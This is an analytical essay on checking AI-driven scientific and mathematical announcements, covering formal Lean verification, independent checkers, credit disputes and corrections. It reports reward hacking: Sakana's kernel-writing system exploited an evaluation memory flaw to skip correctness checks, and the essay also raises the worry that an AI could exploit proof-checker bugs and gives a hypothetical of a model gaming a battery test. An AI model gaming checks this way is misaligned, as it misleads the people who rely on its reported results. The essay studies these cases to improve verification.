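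Outside testing doesn't have to delay a launch, but the company must provide the model early. ARC Prize published its results on the day GPT-6 Astra launched. An outside tester who has to wait for the release will publish after most people have read the company's own score. Epoch AI couldn't test o3 until almost four months after OpenAI reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has dealt with these problems for years. It accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI gave it early access and answered questions about the model's training, which outsiders can't learn about by running tests. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report, so readers can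 discount it accordingly, but they can't tell what it would have contained without the approval requirement.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR also recommended testing models earlier in development, including those that companies use only internally, instead of squeezing the tests into the last weeks before a launch. Its main concern was safety, but earlier testing would also help with capability announcements, because a tester who already knows a laboratory's systems can check a new score faster. The laboratory would still have to give permission.

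Reporting standards are less demanding, because a company can follow them without giving outsiders access. STREAM, a standard published in August 2025, sets out what a company should disclose about its tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, including how it ran the model. It comes with a three-page template. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Both are voluntary, and neither can stop a company from lying, but they make omissions easier to notice.

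Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposes a further rule requiring companies to say what changed when they revise a published score. According to TNW, Chen explains that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while engineers are still settling the model version, setup and grading. This is a fair defence of the revisions, but it also means that a company should have little trouble saying what changed.

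Even basic details are often missing. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy couldn't find the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test in the document that accompanied GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. That rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, and about 0.2 points on a test of 10,000. Without the number of questions, a reader can't tell whether a rival model with a 6% rate is worse or the difference is due to chance.

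## Checking AI proofs and scientific discoveries

Outsiders can verify a proof more easily than a benchmark score. But an announcement that an AI system has solved a famous problem usually contains several claims, and checking the proof settles only some of them.

### Five questions about a result

A reader can ask five things about such an announcement:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Does the checked statement say what the headline says?
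3. Is the result new?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. How many attempts failed?

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. In early 2026 the company Axiom Math made headlines for solving several research questions with AI. But *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one of the company's recent proofs turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. The mathematics may well have been correct, but someone else had already done it.

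| Question | What a formal proof contributes | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Near certainty, once independent checkers accept it | Very little |
| Does it match the headline? | An exact statement to compare with the headline | Someone who understands the definitions |
| Is it new? | Nothing | A literature search, and people who know about unpublished work |
| How much did people contribute? | Nothing | Prompts, transcripts and an honest account of the work |
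| How many attempts failed? | Nothing | The laboratory's records, or a test on problems that somebody else chose |

### What Lean's checker guarantees

Lean lets an author write a proof using shortcuts, which it then expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, which matters because language models often write convincing proofs that are wrong. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", or can assume an extra axiom, but a single command lists every assumption the proof relies on, including these.

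Formal proofs used to take too long for anyone to expect one with an announcement. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AGMAI's exception for proofs that would take too long to formalise should cover fewer results as formalisation gets faster.

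The kernel can't check whether a definition means what people think it means. Suppose a laboratory announces that its model has found a prime number whose square is also prime. This is impossible, because the square of a prime p is divisible by p. But if the Lean file defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself and, by mistake, doesn't exclude 1, then 1 counts as a prime. Its square is also 1, so the theorem "some prime has a prime square" has a one-line proof. The kernel and any other correct checker would accept this proof, because it is valid under the file's definition of "prime".

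In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six misleading Lean files, including one in which 1 counts as a prime, to test what automated checks would catch. All six compiled. Listing the axioms exposed two of them, and rerunning the kernel exposed a third, which had bypassed the kernel the first time. The other three passed every automated check, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

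Some mistakes in definitions are less dangerous because they make a theorem impossible to prove, so people are likely to notice them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, like the one about primes, are more dangerous.

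Reading the definitions can be a lot of work. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases. He thought Axiom's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence that no definition drops a group from the list, since that would have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad.

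Sometimes a formal proof is valid but proves a different theorem from the one the paper announces. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw a paper and a Lean file together could easily assume so.

### A correct theorem with a wrong written proof

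Most AI proofs come as an ordinary paper plus a Lean translation, and the translation may be correct when the paper isn't. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof of this into Lean. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot found the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof of the theorem, so the successful check did not test the original proof.

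They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where one estimate in the paper is stronger than the closest one in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who uses the paper's version of that estimate is relying on something no computer has checked.

They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but an expert can still compare one paper with one Lean file, which is what readers of an announcement usually need. A laboratory could help those readers by saying whether a computer has checked only the main theorem or every numbered result in the paper.

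### Errors in the checker itself

The kernel is software and can have bugs. For years people found very few that mattered, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and discoveries spiked briefly in Lean's kernel and other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a system try this without being asked.

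The usual protection against bugs in a proof checker is to export the proof and run it through several checkers by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that standard set theory is sound. Breitner had only just finished con-leche when the Riemann announcement created an urgent use for it.

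### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the Lean code on 20 November 2026 without a paper, so there was no paper that could disagree with the code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The definition was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists and Lean experts had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean has to assign the zeta function a value there, even though the function has no finite value at that point.

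Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for the day of the announcement, in UTC:

- **16:43.** All 175,187 files had compiled without errors. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **About 18:17.** Lean's kernel had gone through every file a second time and rejected nothing.
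- **19:05.** An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof, after about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.
- **21:19.** Con-leche accepted it too, in a little over three minutes. It also confirmed that the theorems matched a separate file of statements that imported only Mathlib.

The last comparison guards against code that quietly redefines a familiar name. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, a second tool gave the same result before they issued their certificate the next day. They also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

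Older versions of con-leche couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its structures. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, then accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem is evidence of an error in the proof, but Sutherland's record of both is useful because anyone who later saw the same messages might otherwise have thought they had found one.

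Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Although they used Anthropic's product to verify Anthropic's result, the verdicts came from checking programs that other people wrote, and both mathematicians published enough for anyone to repeat the work. Checking the proof with con-leche takes about 50 GB of memory. When Buzzard checked the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 500 GB, an arrangement that leaves the person checking more dependent on the company.

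Alpöge also announced a proof of the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis, a headline that needed qualifying because mathematicians sometimes use that name for a very wide family of functions. According to Sutherland's log, the proof covers only one part of that family, the Dirichlet L-functions. This is still an enormous result, and anyone who could read Lean could check the exact statement.

The code doesn't show who had which idea. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This account gives Claude less credit than "AI proves Riemann hypothesis" does, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders would need the transcripts to confirm it.

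The code also does not explain the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a shorter formal proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and six kernels accepted it the next day.

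The longer version Anthropic released first was enough to show that the theorem was true. Waiting five days would have allowed it to release something much easier to study, but mathematicians working on the problem gained from knowing sooner. The case for waiting about a day is stronger, because the outside checks took roughly that long and running them privately first would have let Alpöge announce the result without the words "I believe".

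### Nine mathematicians read a proof before its release

OpenAI arranged outside checks before announcing the disproof of a geometry conjecture in May 2026. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. More exactly, for any ε above zero, the number should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's unreleased model disproved the conjecture by finding larger and larger sets of points that break this limit for one fixed ε.

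Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof confidentially, and their comments appeared in a companion paper on the day of the announcement. The construction took less than five pages, so people could read it properly without months of work. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution".

The reviewers also used the companion paper to say what the result did not show, and Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes several of them. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that readers couldn't see all the times AI had wrongly claimed a proof. Victor Wang pointed to earlier papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which the model had probably used, and asked whether the three had expected an AI company to build headline results on their work. Tim Gowers assumed that such results would become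 cheaper to produce, and noted that solving many problems might otherwise cost too much.

Signed comments are much more useful than a bare assurance that experts have checked the proof. A reporter writing on the first day had the result, along with the main reasons for caution from people who had read the proof. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also said that a general model, not specially tuned for mathematics, had found the solution without human input. The nine people's endorsement of the proof doesn't extend to that claim, though a reader might assume it does.

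Confidential review also lets the company choose the reviewers. For a short proof, this hardly affects correctness, since any competent reader can look for mistakes afterwards. It affects credit more, because the company may not ask a mathematician whose earlier work it has overlooked.

### Experts review Yang–Mills after its release

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published its model's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The pure theory contains only the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used such theories for decades without a proof of this kind. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts then accepted it in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

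Expert review was still useful after a computer had checked the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about one well-known function, but proving that a quantum field theory "exists" requires first choosing the properties that a theory must have. Choosing too few would make the proof easier, so someone who knows the physics has to judge whether the formal statement includes enough of them.

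The headline also needed care. The theorem was correct, but it proved only existence, which is half of the prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires the lightest particle in the theory to have a mass above zero. That was still open in late November, so a report that AI had "solved Yang–Mills" would have been wrong.

The committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. A Lean file names the library theorems it uses, but it need not name the person who first suggested the strategy. Wang had raised a similar concern about the unit distance result in May, and readers saw it on the first day. In the Yang–Mills case, readers saw the complaint only after the announcement had shaped the news. A company that wants expert judgement on credit would do better to ask for it before release, when it can still correct the paper.

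### First Proof's encrypted answers

Reviewing a finished proof can't show how many other attempts failed. First Proof, a test that 11 mathematicians launched on 5 February 2026, addresses this by choosing the problems in advance. Its ten problems were lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from the organisers' unpublished research. The organisers had already proved all ten and posted their proofs online in encrypted form. Anyone could attempt the problems for about a week before the proofs became readable.

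The design addresses most of the five questions. The organisers wrote the statements, so a company couldn't swap in an easier theorem. The answers were unpublished, so a model shouldn't have been able to look them up. The rules barred human mathematical help. The number of problems was fixed at ten, so readers could work out how many a model had failed from the number it had solved.

Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that, in the first round, a proof nearly identical to the ninth answer already existed and an archived web page contained a sketch of the first answer. The organisers had missed this published material despite being experts on the problems. OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, which made it hard to tell how much of the work was the model's.

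OpenAI said six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of them that same day. About a month later, Howlett (2026) put OpenAI's total at five correct solutions in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google DeepMind's system seemed to have six, although experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies had solved as many as eight of the problems, at least in part.

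OpenAI's phrase "high chance" was reasonably accurate, since it allowed for a mistake and a careful reader should have expected about one failure in six. A headline announcing six solved problems would have been proved wrong within weeks.

Outsiders did much worse with public models. The best of these models solved two problems in the organisers' own tests, and groups that built elaborate software around them solved only one more. Google and OpenAI may have had better models, better software or undisclosed human help. Google said there had been "absolutely no human intervention" in its run, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

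For the second round, the organisers therefore asked to prompt the models themselves, including any unreleased ones. They also planned to pay anonymous reviewers with grants and donations from AI companies. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade the answers of four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Some solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions, and others failed.

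Even this result is easy to misread, because "seven out of ten" counts every problem solved by at least one of four systems. The best system could have solved as few as two problems or as many as seven. Ten problems are also too few to distinguish systems whose scores are close.

A more basic limitation is that the test works only for problems somebody has already solved in private, so it can't verify an unexpected discovery like the unit distance result. It can show how often a system succeeds, which is the context Wood found missing in May. A laboratory that announced a discovery alongside its latest First Proof score would give readers some idea of how reliable the system is. Grading takes a lot of work, though. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the first round's entries included "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

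### A CRISPR-like system and an unpublished rival

Novelty is harder to establish in biology, where much work stays private until publication. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

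*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had also shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

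These statements could all be true. Both groups may have searched similar public databases and found the same thing independently, as often happens in science. Even a perfect literature search by Anthropic would have missed the Copenhagen work, because there was no paper on it.

Dated notes from the Copenhagen team could show that it was first, but not that Claude had used its work. The agents' full logs and prompts could show how much people steered the search. Neither would rule out that Claude learned of the team's work through training, which outsiders can't check.

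If someone else found a mathematical proof or an enzyme system earlier, the result is still valid, but the claim to have discovered it is weaker. Anthropic could have protected itself by announcing that it had found no published description of the system, which would have stayed true when the Copenhagen team came forward. It could also have asked specialists before the announcement whether anyone was working on something similar, but scientists with unpublished findings may not want to tell a company that is about to announce its own.

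### The Clay institute's two-year wait

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills. Under the rules it adopted in 2018, it considers a solution only after a reputable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it.

The wait before a prize is awarded gives people time to find mistakes. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. A reviewer found a serious gap within months, and Wiles did not repair it until September 1994.

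Machine checking removes most of this reason for waiting. If a theorem uses established definitions and several independent checkers accept the proof, waiting another two years is very unlikely to reveal an error. The wait should be longer if the theorem needs thousands of lines of new definitions, because people have to read them, but even that should take months rather than years.

The rule also helps the institute assign credit, which computer checking doesn't do. The institute's advisers consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and they may recommend that the earlier authors share the prize. They can't do this well if nobody understands the argument. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which is a start, but the list doesn't show which result supplied the decisive idea.

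The two years may not have begun for the Riemann proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still lacked a definitive written account. Someone other than Alpöge could write one, as happened with the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 but never sent it to a journal, and other mathematicians published the detailed versions.

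The institute's rule delays a prize but doesn't prevent mathematicians from announcing results in the meantime. Laboratories could similarly announce a theorem as soon as independent checkers accept it, but hold back claims that the model was first, or worked alone, until outsiders have examined the records. Waiting doesn't always settle who deserves credit. When the institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, the proof was no longer in serious doubt, but he turned the prize down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, deserved as much credit as he did.

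## Announcements that were withdrawn or corrected

Scientists and companies have had to take back announcements for several reasons, and some of the results behind them were true. Suppose a laboratory says that its model has designed a battery that charges in one minute. The announcement could fail in four ways:

1. The result is false. The battery takes an hour to charge, and a broken sensor misled the team.
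2. The result is true but already known. A group in Seoul published the same design in 2019.
3. The result is true and new, but its sources get no credit. The battery depends on a coating that somebody else invented, and the paper presents the coating as the model's idea.
4. The model gamed the measurement. The test counts a battery as full once it reaches a certain voltage, and the model found a design that reaches the voltage while storing almost no energy.

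The laboratory has to withdraw a false claim entirely. If the Seoul group discovered the battery first, the battery still works, and the laboratory only has to withdraw its claim of discovery. If the announcement left out an inventor, it needs a citation and a fairer account of what the model did. If the test was gamed, nobody knows how good the battery is until someone measures it again.

### Cold fusion

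On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. They had passed a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The cell gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium. Until their paper came out in April, many physicists who wanted to repeat the experiment had to work from faxed copies and news reports.

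The missing radiation was a serious problem from the start. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of fusion heat should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give a fatal dose to anyone who stood beside the cell for an hour or so. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health and had reported millions of times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed. They suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process, which made the claim harder to refute but much less likely.

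On 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, a team from the California Institute of Technology told a physics meeting in Baltimore that it had found no excess heat and no sign of fusion. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the gamma-ray signal offered as evidence of neutrons had the wrong shape. In November, a US Department of Energy panel found the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive. By then, the state of Utah had set aside $5 million for cold fusion research.

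The journal printed corrections to the paper, including one that added a co-author whom Fleischmann and Pons had left out. But the two chemists never withdrew their claim, unlike the OPERA and BICEP2 teams, who were listed as authors on the papers that corrected their claims.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and references to any solutions he knows of. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted on X in October 2025 about ten problems "listed as open" for which OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

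Bloom replied soon afterwards that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI backed away from the claim the same weekend, and Weil deleted the post.

Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate. Weil changed it to "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades. He may have honestly misread "found solutions", which can mean either locating published solutions or working out new ones. But GPT-5 had produced references to papers, and anyone who opened one would have seen that the problem was solved.

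The mistake also hid the useful fact that GPT-5 had found solutions that Bloom, who knows these problems as well as almost anyone, had missed. OpenAI could have truthfully announced that, and mathematicians would have had good reason to be interested.

### Ten advances and two disputes over credit

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

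The results themselves have held up. OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews of the written proofs and found that no confirmed error remains in any main result. They organised the reviews and wrote some of them, so their audit isn't independent of the reviewers. They also consider the written proof of one result, on the volume of convex bodies, too compressed for anyone to have checked it fully.

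The dispute was about credit. One of the results is an upper limit on how tightly spheres can fill a space with very many dimensions. OpenAI's paper applied the Mellin transform, a standard mathematical operation, to the functions that give this limit, and presented the step as new. Cohn and Miller had already taken this step in *Some Properties of Optimal Functions for Sphere Packing* (2016), which OpenAI did not cite.

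Stephen Miller, one of the two, complained within days. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper first. An hour later, OpenAI's paper ranked above it. Miller could find no contact address for the work and had received no reply two weeks after the announcement.

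Miller believes that the model learned the step from his paper in training, and he told Scientific American that the pattern "points to research misconduct". The similarity doesn't prove that the model learned the step from his paper, since a model or a person could rediscover it. Authors who rediscover a published idea should still cite it once they know about it. Human authors miss citations too, and usually add them after the person they left out emails them. OpenAI made that harder by not giving an email address.

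Another of the ten results answers a question about groups, the objects mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it to any desired accuracy, and for more than 25 years nobody had found one that wasn't sofic. Astra's proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where one of their authors works, says OpenAI's manuscript lists both results as its main inputs.

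The paper properly credited earlier researchers, but the announcement implied that there were none to credit. OpenAI could defend "no progress" as literally true, because nobody had built a non-sofic group before, but most readers would take it to mean that researchers were stuck. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said the earlier papers showed that they weren't. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best, and he blamed "the big PR machine".

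OpenAI changed the wording within about a week. A spokesperson also promised "small updates" to the paper, in line with ordinary academic practice.

### A speed test that the system learned to cheat

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI presented a system that writes small programs for Nvidia chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a common toolkit for building AI. Sakana's paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that the system improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. It also reported speed-ups of at least 50 times on a few kinds of operation.

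Readers soon ran the code. One found that it made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of TechCrunch's report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a bug in the code. He also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

That Friday, within days of the claim, Sakana published an explanation. In the statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, Sakana thanks an X user called main_horse for testing the programs. The system had found a flaw in the way the evaluation code used memory. In a number of cases, this let it skip the correctness check, so a program could be very fast without giving the right answer.

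This could have happened without anyone at Sakana acting dishonestly. The company's system searched for programs that scored well, and some of the best-scoring programs exploited flaws in the test. A very large speed-up was therefore a reason to check the test more closely. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, later listed common tricks of this kind and offered a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed is plausible.

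Simple arithmetic can expose some false speed claims. If a chip can read two trillion bytes a second from memory and a task requires it to read two billion bytes, no program can finish the task in less than a thousandth of a second, so a test that reports a time 50 times shorter is faulty.

### What checking first would have cost

The delays below are rough estimates of how long a check would have held up each announcement, based on the time outsiders took to find the fault.

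| Announcement | Cheapest useful check | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | Ask nuclear physicists to measure neutrons beside a working cell | About a week |
| Ten Erdős problems | Email Bloom, or open the papers GPT-5 had found | A day at most |
| Ten advances | Search the web for each proof's main idea, then send the draft to the authors of any close match | An afternoon for the searches, one or two weeks for replies |
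| Sakana's speed-ups | Rerun the fastest programs on new inputs, with checking code that someone else wrote | One or two days |

For cold fusion, the neutron measurement could only have shown that ordinary fusion wasn't producing the heat. To find out whether there was any extra heat, Fleischmann and Pons also needed to run identical cells with ordinary water, which should not produce fusion. That might have taken another month or two, because palladium absorbs deuterium slowly. Still, given the neutron result alone, they should not have used the word "fusion" at the press conference.

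The estimate of one or two weeks for the ten advances assumes that OpenAI would have written to all the specialists at once and that they would all have answered, but some wouldn't have. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen apologises to a researcher named Lijie for not having looked earlier at the written proof of another of the ten results, and criticises the proof for burying its main new idea deep in the paper. A company can't wait indefinitely for replies, but it can set a deadline and say in the announcement who had not replied.

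A laboratory can also ask other AI systems to review a proof, which takes hours. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed all of these mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. AI reviews can also miss errors. The paper also describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof.

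### What a good correction contains

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals that, when they correct an article, they should publish a notice that lists the changes and cites the original, date the new version, and keep the old ones. Earlier versions online should carry a note that a newer one exists.

An AI company should do the same, and should also put the correction where it made the claim. If a vice president announced a breakthrough on X, most people who saw the post won't see a footnote in a revised paper. The correction should be about as prominent as the claim. If the claim was at the top of the company's news page, the correction should be too.

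A correction should also name the error. Readers can't learn what was wrong from a note like "We have updated this page for clarity." Weil could have left the post up and replied to it: "This was wrong. GPT-5 didn't solve these ten problems. It found published solutions that the site's owner hadn't known about." Anyone who came across the original would then have seen the correction underneath. Deleting the post stopped it from spreading further, but people who had already read it got no notice, and later readers had to rely on screenshots and news stories.

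Sakana responded much better. It replied publicly on X, where the criticism had appeared, described the flaw in its test and thanked the person who found it.

OpenAI's correction in August was weaker. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* now describes each result as progress on "a long-standing open problem", but does not disclose that the wording was changed. Willison (2026), a blog entry from the day of the announcement, says that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, whereas OpenAI's page now gives roughly $2,000 as the total. Willison may have misread the page, or OpenAI may have changed it, and readers can't tell which without a version history.

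Scientific American's article on the dispute over whether ten problems had seen any progress carries a dated note about two corrections to the article, one of them to the spelling of Miller's first name. OpenAI's practice had improved by October, when it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with a procedure for revising papers and citations. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) could link to a public history file. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

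Sienicki and Sienicki reported an apparent error in one of the ten proofs, then withdrew the objection after finding that their software had dropped a bar from above a symbol when it extracted the text from a PDF. The bar meant "not", so a probability of failure had become a probability of success. They argue that withdrawn objections should stay on record with the reason for withdrawal. Otherwise someone may find the old criticism years later and believe it.

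### How fast preprints and journals retract

Some people think that laboratories needn't check much beforehand, because the public will find any mistakes quickly. The best figures for this view come from research on Covid-19. A team at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi looked at papers on the disease that appeared between January 2020 and March 2022 and were later retracted. The median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles, according to Science Chronicle's *COVID-19 saw more retractions in science journals than preprints*.

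Openness probably explains part of the gap. When a preprint wrongly claimed that the Covid-19 virus contained pieces of HIV, scientists left 135 comments on its preprint server page alone, and the authors soon withdrew it.

But the comparison has serious limits. The study, itself a preprint, covers only 40 preprints and 143 articles, all on one disease at a time when unusually many people were reading. The preprints were retracted mostly because of doubts about data or results, whereas the leading reasons for the articles were fake peer review and duplicate publication, which an editor may need months to investigate. The study also counts only retracted papers, so a bad preprint that nobody noticed doesn't lengthen the median time to retraction. Without knowing how many papers of each kind contained errors, nobody can say which system catches more of them.

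### Whether the correction reaches people

Even a correction on the first day helps only the people who see it. The best evidence comes from scientific papers. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% of the passages mentioned the retraction. Some authors may have finished writing before the retraction, and a few may have known about it and not thought it relevant, but these were trained readers with a professional reason to check.

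Nobody seems to have measured how often people who repeat a claim from an AI announcement pass on later corrections, so there are only scattered examples. Willison's entry still quoted OpenAI's "no progress" wording in September, weeks after OpenAI had removed it. *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, a Monash Lens article from about ten days after the announcement, describes the ten results and praises OpenAI's statement on responsibility for acknowledging concerns about attribution. It doesn't mention that mathematicians were accusing the company of failing to give attribution. By contrast, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) has a dated update above the original story, so anyone who opens it now learns of the problem first.

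Public correction also depends on people like Bloom, Miller and main_horse giving up their time. They are most likely to do so for a famous claim, so a lesser-known one with the same fault might go uncorrected for years.

There is still a good case for leaving some checking to the public. OpenAI's reviewers missed mistakes in eleven preprints, and a longer private review might have missed some of them too. If a check would take six months, labelling the result as unchecked may be enough. That doesn't excuse skipping an email, a web search or a second run of the code, since each takes a day or two at most and would have caught the main fault in one of the three AI cases.

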